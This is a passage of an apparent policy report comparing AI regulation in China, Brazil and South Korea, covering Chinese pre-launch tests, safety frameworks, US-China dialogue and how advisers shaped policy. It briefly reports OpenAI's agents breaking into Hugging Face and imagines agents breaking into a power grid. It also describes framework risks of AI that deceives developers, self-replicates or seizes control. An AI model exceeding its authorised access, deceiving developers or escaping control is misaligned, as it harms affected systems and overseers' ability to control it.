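The most important regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices online speech. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, apply to apps that choose videos, rank products or assign deliveries. Apps must let users switch off personalised recommendations. Platforms may not use algorithms to charge customers unfairly different prices, and delivery platforms must protect couriers' pay, rest and working hours. The protection for couriers followed public anger over a 2020 magazine report on delivery riders who broke traffic laws to meet deadlines set by software.

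Much of this resembles what European campaigners want. But the same rules also require platforms to promote "positive energy", a Communist Party phrase for uplifting and loyal content, and they do not apply to police surveillance. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects them, and refuse one made without any human involvement. However, people in China have few independent courts or campaign groups to help them use these rights against the state, whereas the Dutch opponents who defeated SyRI had both.

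Providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must file their algorithms with the CAC within ten working days of launch. They describe the algorithm's type and purpose and submit a self-assessment, and the CAC publishes a short summary. China's register covers algorithms that companies use, unlike the Dutch register, which covers those used by public bodies. The regulator learns far more from China's register than the public does.

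### What a provider must do before launch

In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the CAC published draft rules for generative AI that would have required training data and generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed. The final Interim Measures, which the CAC issued that July with six other agencies, only require effective steps to improve accuracy. They cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so research and internal use are exempt.

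Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites people to overthrow the state. They must also prevent discrimination by ethnicity, sex, age and health, among other grounds. A service that can influence public opinion, which in practice includes most public chatbots, needs a security assessment. TC260, China's technical committee for cyber security standards, explained how to carry one out in February 2024, and a national standard based on its document took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 version, a provider goes through roughly these steps:

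1. It samples each source of training data and rejects any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful.
2. People check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the whole training set, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
3. The provider compiles at least 10,000 blocked keywords and at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Eight of these risks concern political and social order and nine concern discrimination. The rest include trade secrets, personal rights and unreliable answers in specialised fields.
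4. It puts at least 1,000 of the questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
5. It asks at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and 300 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.
6. It sends the results, the keywords and the questions to the CAC's provincial office, which examines the service and passes the file to Beijing.

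The fifth step stops developers from passing a test of forbidden content by making their chatbots refuse anything about politics or history. TC260 requires a chatbot to answer ordinary questions on Chinese culture, beliefs and geography. The standard does not require perfect censorship, since a model can give 100 bad answers out of 1,000 and still pass the fourth step.

The last step, which the CAC calls a filing, works like a licence because a public service that needs it cannot lawfully start without it. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that officials put batches of questions to the models, many about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. By the end of March 2025, 346 generative AI services had completed the filing. A company that builds an app on a model already on file goes through a simpler local registration.

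None of the required tests measures whether a model could deceive its developers, copy itself or help someone make a pathogen. In its 2024 document, TC260 told providers to watch for AI that deceives people or replicates itself, but it set no pass mark for either. A laboratory could run a dangerous model internally without an assessment, because the Interim Measures apply only once a service is offered to the public. The EU's product law has a similar gap.

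### Labels and human-like companions

Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Some labels are visible or audible to users, and others are in the file's metadata, which platforms must check. If a platform finds no label there but detects other signs that AI made the content, it must warn users that the content may be synthetic.

The newest rules, in force since 15 July 2026, cover services that imitate a human personality and form an emotional bond with the user. In its draft of December 2025, the CAC proposed banning providers from designing these services to addict users or replace human relationships. Services would remind users after two hours of continuous use that they were talking to a machine, and a human would take over if a user expressed an intention to commit suicide. Children would need a guardian's consent to use emotional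 companions. Providers would have to carry out a security assessment at launch and again when a service reached one million registered users. These provisions address present harms to ordinary people and have little to do with protecting the Party.

The 2022 and 2023 rules have also outlasted a change in the leadership's priorities. Beijing was disciplining its technology companies when it began drafting the algorithm rules, but by early 2025 Xi was publicly encouraging the same entrepreneurs. The CAC kept the registry and the assessments and added to them. The State Council planned to submit a draft of a general AI law to the legislature in both 2023 and 2024, but dropped it from its 2025 plan. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 include an article on AI, but it mostly commits the state to supporting research and monitoring risks, and places no specific duty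 on developers.

### Loss of control in the two frameworks

In Chinese policy, warnings about catastrophe appear in a different kind of document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 published in September 2024. The law firm DLA Piper's summary, *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024), describes principles such as a "people-centered approach" and "developing AI for good", followed by a classification of risks. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, provides TC260's English translation in *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). The framework's ethical risks include future AI that acquires resources on its own, replicates itself, becomes self-aware and ends up "attempting to seize control from humans". MIRI describes much the same danger, though it does not think an AI would need to be self-aware.

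Version 2.0 followed in September 2025. The CAC guided the work and the national computer emergency response centre took part, according to the announcement translated in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, from the technology newsletter Geopolitechs. The drafters added a principle that includes the words *fangfan shikong*, "preventing loss of control", and wrote that nobody can rule out an unexpected leap in AI's intelligence. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025), from the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, adds that the new version grades risks and provides for updating the countermeasures. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that it gives more detailed technical recommendations than the first version for each stage of a system's life.

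Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, called the revision a "major leap" in the logic of governance. He thinks the main aim has moved from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control (China Daily, 2025). He named national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity among the things the framework protects. The CAC published his commentary on its website, so it presumably did not object to his interpretation.

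Neither version is binding. A company that ignored both would break no law as long as its services met the content and labelling rules.

| Subject | Official text | Binding rule | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth and adoption | 2017 plan, AI Plus | Mostly targets for officials | State Council and its ministries |
| Forbidden content | Interim Measures of 2023 | Security assessment, filing | CAC and its provincial offices |
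| Consumers, couriers and lonely users | Algorithm rules of 2022, companion rules of 2026 | Limits on pricing, work schedules and design | CAC with other agencies |
| Loss of control | Frameworks of 2024 and 2025 | No specific duty on developers | A network of research institutes |

The China AI Safety and Development Association, in the last row, links universities and laboratories, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai laboratory. Chinese experts presented it in Paris in February 2025 as the country's counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes. Its Chinese name puts "development" before "safety". It has no regulatory powers, and its public work has consisted largely of meetings and exchanges with foreigners. Britain's institute, by comparison, has about 100 staff and tests unreleased models.

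### Leaders and scientists

Some of China's warnings about AI risk come from its top leaders. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Party's leading body, that AI brings unprecedented opportunities and risks. He asked for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Three months earlier, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang had compared AI safety to a car's brakes, arguing that drivers who can't rely on their brakes can't accelerate with confidence. The signatories of the Paris Call later also described safety as a condition for speed.

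Some Chinese scientists have given stronger warnings. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, has signed joint statements with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power, and deceiving its developers. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned the UN Security Council in 2023 about the risk of human extinction. Scientists like these advise the government and help draft its documents. They could plausibly have brought the international existential-risk camp's argument into TC260's frameworks, although this can't be proved from the wording.

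### What *anquan* means

These documents are hard to interpret in translation because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, the usual Chinese translation of the name could stay the same. Xi's doctrine of national security also uses the word broadly, to cover the Party's hold on power as well as the economy, food and computer networks. The word can therefore apply both to a chatbot that insults Xi and to a model that resists shutdown.

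In July 2024, the Party's Central Committee decided to establish a system for supervising AI *anquan*, a word that can mean either "safety" or "security". Many Western readers took this as a commitment to AI safety. The sentence appears in a passage on public safety that also covers natural disasters, food, medicines and cyber security. Its placement is equally consistent with trying to prevent large AI accidents and with trying to censor content.

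In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Carnegie Endowment analysts Sheehan and Singer (2025) argue that China's concern is real and growing. They treat the second framework as a roadmap for future standards and find increasing worry about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. A precedent supports their reading: TC260's 2024 instructions on generative AI began as a technical document and became a national standard the following year. The frameworks could develop in the same way. The Central Committee's decision and Xi's remarks to the Politburo also suggest that the concern is sincere, because they were addressed to Chinese officials rather than foreign diplomats.

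Those who see diplomatic positioning can cite the frameworks themselves. In its introduction to the first, TC260 says it wrote the framework to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, a foreign-policy proposal, and to promote consensus among governments. Science and Technology Daily presents the second as a way to promote global consensus on AI security, ethics and regulation. The association's main audience also seems to be abroad. Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), doubted that Beijing would act on such risks at all, citing its record of concealing or mishandling disasters and its desire to catch up with the United States.

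A third reading depends on the broad meaning of *anquan*. Officials may sincerely want AI under control, but by control they mainly mean the state's control over what people read and how they organise. The pre-launch tests are the best evidence. TC260 knew about self-replication when it wrote them, but set pass marks for political content and none for dangerous capabilities.

Each reading explains part of the record. A government can fear losing control of AI and also advertise that fear to gain influence. Sceptics have shown that the concern has not yet changed what a developer must do. Adding a test of biological or hacking abilities to the CAC's security assessment, or requiring companies to report dangerous models before any public service existed, would be much stronger evidence of real concern than another framework.

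### China's proposals for the world

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. He wanted AI to remain under human control and called for an international body within the UN framework. He also said every country has an equal right to develop AI, and he opposed forming exclusive groups and obstructing other countries' technology. His objection to obstruction was aimed at American export controls. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, with more than 140 co-sponsors, on helping developing countries build AI capacity.

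In July 2025, three days after the White House published its plan to win the AI race, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally headquartered in Shanghai. China offers poorer countries access to AI and a say in its governance, much as India's summit did, and expects influence and customers in return. The offer still appeals to governments that the leading laboratories ignore. China would also have more allies in a UN body than in the network of safety institutes, most of whose members are close to Washington.

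China has also pursued smaller agreements. In November 2026 it agreed with Australia to set up a dialogue on AI safety, governance and applications, according to *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制*, a report by the Taiwanese news outlet UDN. That month the Chinese and Dutch foreign ministers backed multilateral governance of military AI with a role for the UN, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad, which cites the *South China Morning Post*.

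### The dialogue with the United States

The agreement that attracted the most attention came from Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. *Urgent* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a separate channel for communicating about AI incidents.

The Chinese foreign ministry calls the two countries' AI talks the China-US AI Dialogue, while the White House calls them the Super Intelligence Dialogue (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to use President Trump's preferred term. The ministry replied that China "respects the US side's wording", without saying that China would adopt it (Mint, *US-China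 AI hotline?*). The difference matters little in practice, since Trump's term covers the same technology.

The two governments also differ on which meeting was the first. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), in the Party-owned newspaper Global Times, relays the Chinese commerce ministry's statement that the first dialogue took place at trade talks earlier that month. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* cites the American administration as placing the inaugural talks in November. Officials from the two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. The new talks are part of the trade negotiations, led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, so a dispute over tariffs or chips could easily interrupt them.

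Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Three days before the meeting, Washington had restricted Chinese access to chips in overseas data centres.

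Bessent went further in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, saying the leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, from the US government broadcaster VOA, notes that no written statement after the talks included this. In November 2024, Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put it in writing. They have not done so for the agreement Bessent describes, so his account is so far one participant's recollection.

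Taiwan's *United Daily News* reported that the two sides had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. It is unclear whether that round took place.

### What the incident channel would need

OpenAI's agents had shown that summer why such a channel might be useful. If an American company's agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was under attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche on this danger. It also quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asks how the text defines an "incident" and "who sits at each end" of the channel.

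Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic system requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to report to each other, and employ technical staff to handle the messages. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic damage, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes research accidents from deliberate attacks, and thinks anything that involves nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly.

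China has part of a domestic system for reporting incidents. Since November 2025, network operators have had to report serious cyber security incidents within hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one hour. The rule best suits an organisation whose own network is damaged. It less clearly covers a laboratory that notices its model behaving dangerously before anyone outside is hurt. The United States has no general federal duty to report such an event.

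Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese business publication Caixin five days after the meeting, also wanted the dialogue to turn to what developers must do before releasing a system. The two governments would bring different experience to that discussion, since China has compulsory tests that focus on what a chatbot may say, while the United States has a voluntary review, with a secret threshold, of how well a model can hack. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. In his view, the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

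## Brazil and South Korea, where one law holds several framings

Brazil and South Korea wrote general AI laws after the European Commission published its proposal, and both borrowed its idea of stricter rules for riskier uses. South Korea's AI Basic Act, also translated as the AI Framework Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. It combines industrial policy, duties for sensitive uses and safety rules for the largest models. Brazil's Senate passed a bill with much stronger rights for individuals in December 2024, but in July 2026 the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, postponed its vote until after the October elections.

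### Brazil's bill and the commission of jurists

In September 2021 the Chamber passed a short AI bill that consisted mostly of principles. The Senate did not adopt it and in early 2022 asked a commission of 18 jurists to draft an alternative. They held hearings with companies, researchers and campaigners, and delivered a report of about 900 pages a few days after ChatGPT was released. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced their draft in May 2023 as Bill 2338/2023.

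The jurists built the bill around the people AI systems affect. In the Senate's version, everyone has a right to privacy and protection from discrimination, and a right to know when they are dealing with AI. If a high-risk system affects them, they can also demand an explanation, contest the result and ask a human to review it. Brazil's data protection law already lets people request a review of a fully automated decision, but in 2019 President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed a requirement that a human carry it out.

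The bill sorts AI systems into three tiers and bans the top one. According to Gazeta's *Senado aprova regras para uso da inteligência artificial*, the banned tier includes systems that public authorities use to rank people by social behaviour for access to services, if the ranking is "illegitimate or disproportionate". Brasil 247's *Regulamentação da IA deve ser votada na Câmara* also lists autonomous weapons and systems that predict crimes from personality traits. The high-risk tier covers uses such as recruitment, promotion at work, school admissions, medical diagnosis and the allocation of emergency services. The bill imposes light duties on all other systems.

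### What the Senate changed

An earlier draft had also classed as high-risk the systems that digital platforms use to produce, recommend and distribute content. The rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, said the party groups had agreed to remove that clause so that the bill could advance. Brazilians had been arguing for years about whether regulating platforms amounts to censorship, and an AI bill that covered social media feeds would have become part of that argument.

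Senators also made it optional for most developers to assess a system's risk level before launch. They made the bill stricter elsewhere by adding duties for general-purpose models, which the jurists had barely considered, and by requiring AI companies to pay for the copyrighted works they use in training. This gave Brazil's artists and publishers more than the EU's AI Act gives European ones, since that law only makes developers adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data.

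Brazil's National Confederation of Industry argued that the bill would burden companies and hold back innovation. Digital rights groups wanted it to pass but objected to the loss of the platform clause and to exceptions that would let police use facial recognition in public places.

### The postponed vote in the Chamber

Hugo Motta, the president of the Chamber, said in May 2026 that parliament could not delay any longer. TNOnline's *Câmara vai votar a IA, diz Motta* reported that he expected a special committee to present its version on 9 June and that the committee would probably change the Senate's text. Luísa Canziani, who had steered the lighter 2021 bill through the Chamber, chairs the committee.

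On 9 June Motta postponed the vote because the text was unfinished and he wanted an agreement with the Senate first (Lins 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). If deputies amend the bill, it has to return to the Senate, and Diário do Nordeste's *Projetos sobre IA ganham força no Congresso* describes the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, as looking for a compromise to avoid that. The same article quotes a law professor, Alisson Possa, who wants the rules passed together with incentives for Brazilian technology, so that global companies cannot use regulation to keep local competitors out.

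In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that Congress had delayed the general AI bill until after the elections. Meanwhile, companies had to follow the electoral court's strict rules on AI in the campaign. TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026) reported that a Chamber committee had approved a narrower consumer bill, which provides for human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination. Parts of the rights agenda could therefore become law even if the general bill does not.

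### Brazil's investment plan and the developmentalist label

President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's government presented a national AI plan in July 2024, while the Senate was still working on the bill. The plan proposed spending 23 billion reais, then about $4 billion, by 2028.

| Part of the plan | Billion reais | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation in business | 13.79 | 60% |
| Infrastructure and development, including a supercomputer | 5.79 | 25% |
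| Public services | 1.76 | 8% |
| Training and education | 1.15 | 5% |
| Projects with immediate effect | 0.44 | 2% |
| Support for regulation and governance | 0.10 | 0.4% |

Oldenburg and Papyshev call Brazilian policy "developmentalist determinism". In their view, Brazil treats AI as a precondition for progress and uses governance to raise national productivity, without questioning what the technology is for or who has power over it. The plan's budget supports much of this description, but the bill does not, because it bans some AI systems regardless of their economic value and lets individuals challenge other systems.

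Their account rests on Brazil's national strategies, which the executive writes, and does not discuss the Senate's bill. The label therefore fits the executive better than the legislature. But the executive can start spending without the Chamber's agreement on the bill, so Brazil has already put the development framing into practice, while most of the critical narrative depends on a bill the Chamber has not yet voted on.

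### The Seoul summit and the safety institute

South Korea discussed catastrophic risk more while developing its law, because on 21 and 22 May 2024 it co-hosted, with Britain, the summit that followed Bletchley Park. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration there that named innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety.

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, the Korean companies Samsung and Naver, and China's Zhipu AI, also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. No government had secured such a promise from so many developers, but each company set its own limit and would break no law by exceeding it. Several missed the deadline for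 their frameworks.

South Korea opened an AI Safety Institute that November inside a state electronics research institute, with plans for about 30 staff. The AI Basic Act later gave the safety institute a legal basis, and the institute drafted the guideline that explains the Act's safety duties for large models. It resembles Britain's institute more in purpose than in size, but unlike Britain's, it works alongside a law that places duties on developers.

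### What the AI Basic Act contains

The National Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024, three weeks after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and 12 days after it impeached him. Choi notes in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* that the Act merged 19 bills and had overwhelming support from both parties.

The purpose clause of South Korea's AI law names both "human rights and dignity" and "national competitiveness" in CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, calls South Korea the first country to put a national strategy, industrial policy and regulation into a single AI statute. ITIF likes the combination but thinks the regulatory part could undermine the rest.

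The longest part of South Korea's law promotes AI. The science ministry must write an AI plan every three years, and the government may support research, training data, data centres, start-ups and the recruitment of specialists. The government combines this development framing with a race framing. Its slogan, "AI G3", refers to its goal of joining the United States and China as one of the top three AI powers.

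The regulatory part has three main sets of duties:

- Providers of generative or high-impact AI must tell users that they are using it, and label AI-generated content.
- Providers of high-impact AI must manage risks, explain results where technically feasible, protect users, arrange human oversight and keep records. The Act lists ten areas, including hiring, loans, health care, policing and public services.
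- Developers of very large models must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life, monitor safety accidents and report to the ministry.

A government decree applies the last set to systems that were trained using at least 10^26 operations, use state-of-the-art technology and pose risks with broad and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. The law firm Baker Botts says companies can determine the number of operations by theoretical calculation, statistical estimate or hardware logs.

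The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), a small sum for a large company. The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that the government will fine companies only if they ignore an order to correct a violation. It also repeats the incorrect claim that South Korea is the first country with legal safety duties for frontier models. The EU's duties for such models started in August 2025 and California's at the beginning of January 2026.

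### How the ministry narrowed the Act

Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, gives the most detailed account of the period between the vote and the start date. As other countries turned against strict regulation, critics called for a delay, and one legislator proposed postponing enforcement for three years. The National Human Rights Commission, a state body, urged caution about any delay. The ministry kept the start date but reduced the law's reach through decrees and guidelines, which do not need parliament's approval.

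Among other changes, the guideline treats most uses as high-impact only if they are fully automated, a condition the Act does not set for hiring or public services. Under the guideline, the Dutch childcare benefits model would probably not have counted as high-impact, because officials checked the applications it flagged.

The other change is in whom the law protects. The Act requires companies to protect "users", which it defines as those who receive an AI product or service. In the EU, an employer that buys a hiring tool has duties towards applicants. The Korean ministry decided that such an employer is itself a user, so the developer has to protect the employer. Macao News' *Disagreements emerge over South Korea’s ‘world-first’ AI law* reports that Minbyun, a human rights lawyers' group, objects that the law protects hospitals and financial companies instead of the people AI harms.

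Park agrees with the lawyers on this point, although he opposes the EU-style law they wanted. He compares AI to pollution, which harms people even if they bought nothing from the factory. He also points out that the guidelines do not bind judges, who could still read the Act as placing duties on employers.

### A hiring tool and a very large model

Suppose a company in Brazil uses software that scores job applications to reject a candidate. The Senate's bill would class the software as high-risk. The candidate could ask why she was rejected, challenge the score and have a person reconsider it. Exame's *Marco Legal da Inteligência Artificial (PL 2338)* (2026) adds that companies might have to look for discrimination and other risks before using such a tool.

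In South Korea, hiring software counts as high-impact only if it decides without human involvement, so an employer could presumably avoid the rules by having someone approve its choices. Even when the tool is fully automated, the developer owes most of its duties to the employer. The only provision aimed at job candidates calls for an assessment of effects on fundamental rights, but companies only have to "endeavor" to carry it out and face no penalty for skipping it. The privacy law protects candidates better. Since 2024, it has let people demand an explanation of a fully automated decision and, in some cases, refuse the decision.

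For very large general-purpose models, the difference between the two countries is reversed. Brazil's bill has no compute threshold. It would require developers to test and document models with systemic risk, but it defines that risk by a model's effects on fundamental rights, so a lot would depend on how the regulator applies the definition. South Korea's law sets a numerical compute threshold, and its duty covers a model's whole life, which may include models still in the laboratory.

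| | Brazil's bill, Senate text | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Several, including autonomous weapons | None |
| Hiring tool | High-risk | High-impact if fully automated |
| Whom the hiring duties protect | Applicants | Mainly employers |
| Very large model | Tests and documentation if it has systemic risk | Risk management and reports above 10^26 operations, with two further conditions |
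| Maximum fine | 50 million reais (about $9 million) | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

In January 2026 the Korean ministry said that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met its criteria. That is hard to reconcile with estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which Park cites, of 5 × 10^26 operations for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The ministry either distrusts the estimates or thinks the models fail another condition. The second view became harder to defend that summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

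No Korean model is near the threshold, so at present the safety duties could affect only foreign developers, most of them American. The duties therefore place little burden on the domestic industry, but enforcing them is delicate because South Korea depends on the United States for its defence and for access to the best models.

### The first year in South Korea

The ministry promised to impose no fines for at least a year and to investigate only serious cases during that time, such as deaths or human rights abuses. It also said that no domestic service yet counted as high-impact. Most Koreans were therefore likely to notice the labelling more than the rest of the Act in 2026.

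Cho (2026), in *Could you be fined for AI content?*, reports that police recorded 3,411 cases of online sexual crime in a crackdown that ended in October 2025, and that 35.2% of them involved deepfakes. The law addresses deepfakes by requiring a label that people can see or hear on realistic fake images, video and sound. But its duties fall on the companies that provide AI tools, not on the people who use them, and Park notes that anyone can crop a visible mark out of a picture.

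Industry's main complaint is uncertainty. CCIA (2025), an American technology trade association, asked for clearer definitions and a better procedure for deciding what is high-impact. Lim Jung-wook, who co-heads a Korean start-up association, asked "Why do we have to be the first to do this?" Foreign providers have the same duties as Korean ones, and the size thresholds determine only which foreign providers must appoint a representative in South Korea. Start-ups therefore overstated the difference when they told reporters that every Korean company has to comply but only the largest foreign ones do. However, a small foreign company without a representative may be much harder to pursue.

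Civil society groups quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre complained, by contrast, that the regulation in the draft decree was "virtually non-existent". That is a fair description of the rules on high-impact services, at least for now, since the ministry itself said that no domestic service qualified as high-impact.

The Act has survived a change of government. Lee Jae-myung's Democratic Party took the presidency in June 2025 and let it take effect. But in an action plan completed in February 2026, the presidential AI council told the ministry to revise the new rules and prepare amendments to the Act. The amendment that took effect on 21 July instead requires public bodies to consider AI products first when they buy and supports people who have difficulty using AI, according to the Korean business daily Edaily. Companies were still unsure what counted as high-impact.

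### What came from Brussels

Foreign governments often follow EU rules, a pattern the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect". It works partly through trade, because exporters have to meet European standards anyway. *EU AI법 집행 본격화* (이 and 남, 2026) reported that Korean industry expected European enforcement to add little burden at home, but that companies selling abroad would have to prepare for it. The effect also works through imitation. Vietnam passed a general AI law in December 2025, Peru has one, and Chile's lower house has approved another.

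South Korea took from the EU the idea of one law for all sectors with a list of sensitive uses, but not the bans, the large fines or the division of duties between developers and the organisations that use their systems. Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act* (2025) sets out many of these differences. The Korean law's term "high-impact" came from a Canadian bill that lapsed in January 2025. Park traces its safety duties for large models to the Bletchley and Seoul declarations and partly to SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed.

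Domestic politics explains much of the choice of framings. According to Park, the science ministry inherited the powers of a telecommunications regulator and wanted authority over AI before other ministries claimed it. It put promotion and regulation in one bill so that supporters of each would accept the other. The concern for "users" makes more sense in telephone regulation, where a business customer may need protection from a powerful network operator.

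Park is not a neutral source, because he advised the ministry against the EU's approach in 2021 and chaired the group whose draft became the model for the council's proposed changes. His claims about the ministry's motives rest partly on his own observation. But the record supports what he says about the influence of campaigners. The ministry had wanted the law to state the principle that AI should be allowed first and regulated later. Civil society groups and the Human Rights Commission opposed this, an earlier bill lapsed in 2024, and the final Act left the principle out.

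Brazil's bill is closer to the European model, with bans, a long high-risk list and rights for affected people. Domestic arguments led to its copyright payments and decided the fate of its platform clause. The jurists also had a precedent in Brazil's 2018 data protection law, which borrowed heavily from Europe.

Europe has since become a less settled model. Its rules for hiring tools will not start until December 2027, almost two years after South Korea began applying its version. The Korean ministry plans to revise its guideline on assessing fundamental rights once the EU publishes a template.

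## How the narratives reached governments

Park could explain where parts of South Korea's AI law came from because he took part in the argument over it. Few other cases have such a witness, and in most the record shows only that advocates said something and a government later did something similar. Better evidence comes from people who were present when officials wrote a clause, from wording that officials copied, or from a policy that changed immediately after a known intervention.

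### Advisers and their funders

The existential-risk camp has the best-documented network in Washington. Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and now called Coefficient Giving, funded the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks during Biden's presidency. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the foundation also funded RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Transformer discloses that it gets most of its funding from the same foundation, so hostility is unlikely to have biased its account.

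A fellowship is evidence of access but little evidence of influence, since a fellow can spend a year in a senator's office without changing a bill. The evidence of influence is stronger for Biden's executive order of October 2023. In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND had helped draft the order's reporting requirement for large training runs, citing a recording of an internal RAND meeting and a researcher who knew about the drafting. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity. No other case links a funder, an adviser and a binding rule so closely, but it doesn't show that Open Philanthropy chose the rule. RAND has studied nuclear war for the American government since the 1940s, and its researchers could have come to worry about AI and pathogens without a grant.

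People from the same circle worked on the chip export controls of October 2022. Transformer cites a Wired report that traces the key work to several people who overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford and later became RAND's president. Part of the reasoning was that artificial general intelligence might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to have it would gain a lasting advantage. MIRI holds similar beliefs about the technology but rejects the race. Officials concerned about catastrophe can therefore accept or reject the race framing, depending on whether they think anyone could control what the winner builds.

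In April 2023 Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had put money into Anthropic, wrote a *Financial Times* essay calling for a slowdown in AI development. In June the British government put him in charge of its taskforce on foundation models. Sunak probably already took the risk of extinction seriously and picked someone who agreed with him, since he had met the heads of the AI companies in May and announced the summit before he appointed Hogarth. Hogarth's influence is clearer after his appointment, when he recruited many of the researchers who turned the taskforce into a testing organisation.

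Some critical scholars shaped policy directly as government officials. The sociologist Alondra Nelson led Biden's science office for much of 2022, while it wrote the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who studies algorithmic fairness, helped write it. The Blueprint continued to influence policy after Nelson left the White House in February 2023. Eight months later, Biden told his budget office to make parts of it compulsory for federal agencies.

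Trump gave similar positions to technology investors. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became his AI adviser, and Sriram Krishnan came from Andreessen Horowitz to work on AI policy. Vance had also been a venture capitalist. *Risk Assessment*, an opinion article in The New Republic, infers that Sacks probably drafted the December 2025 order against state AI laws, because Trump knows too little about AI to have done it. Presidents rarely draft their own orders, so that argument would fit almost any adviser. The order itself is better evidence of Sacks's influence, because it assigned him and Michael Kratsios to write a legislative proposal on pre-emption. The best evidence is the delay of the frontier-model order in May 2026 after the reported calls from Sacks and others.

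Each of these advisers worked for a leader who had chosen them. Their views can therefore explain the details of a policy, such as a threshold of 10^26 operations, much better than why the leader wanted that kind of policy.

### How companies used the race with China

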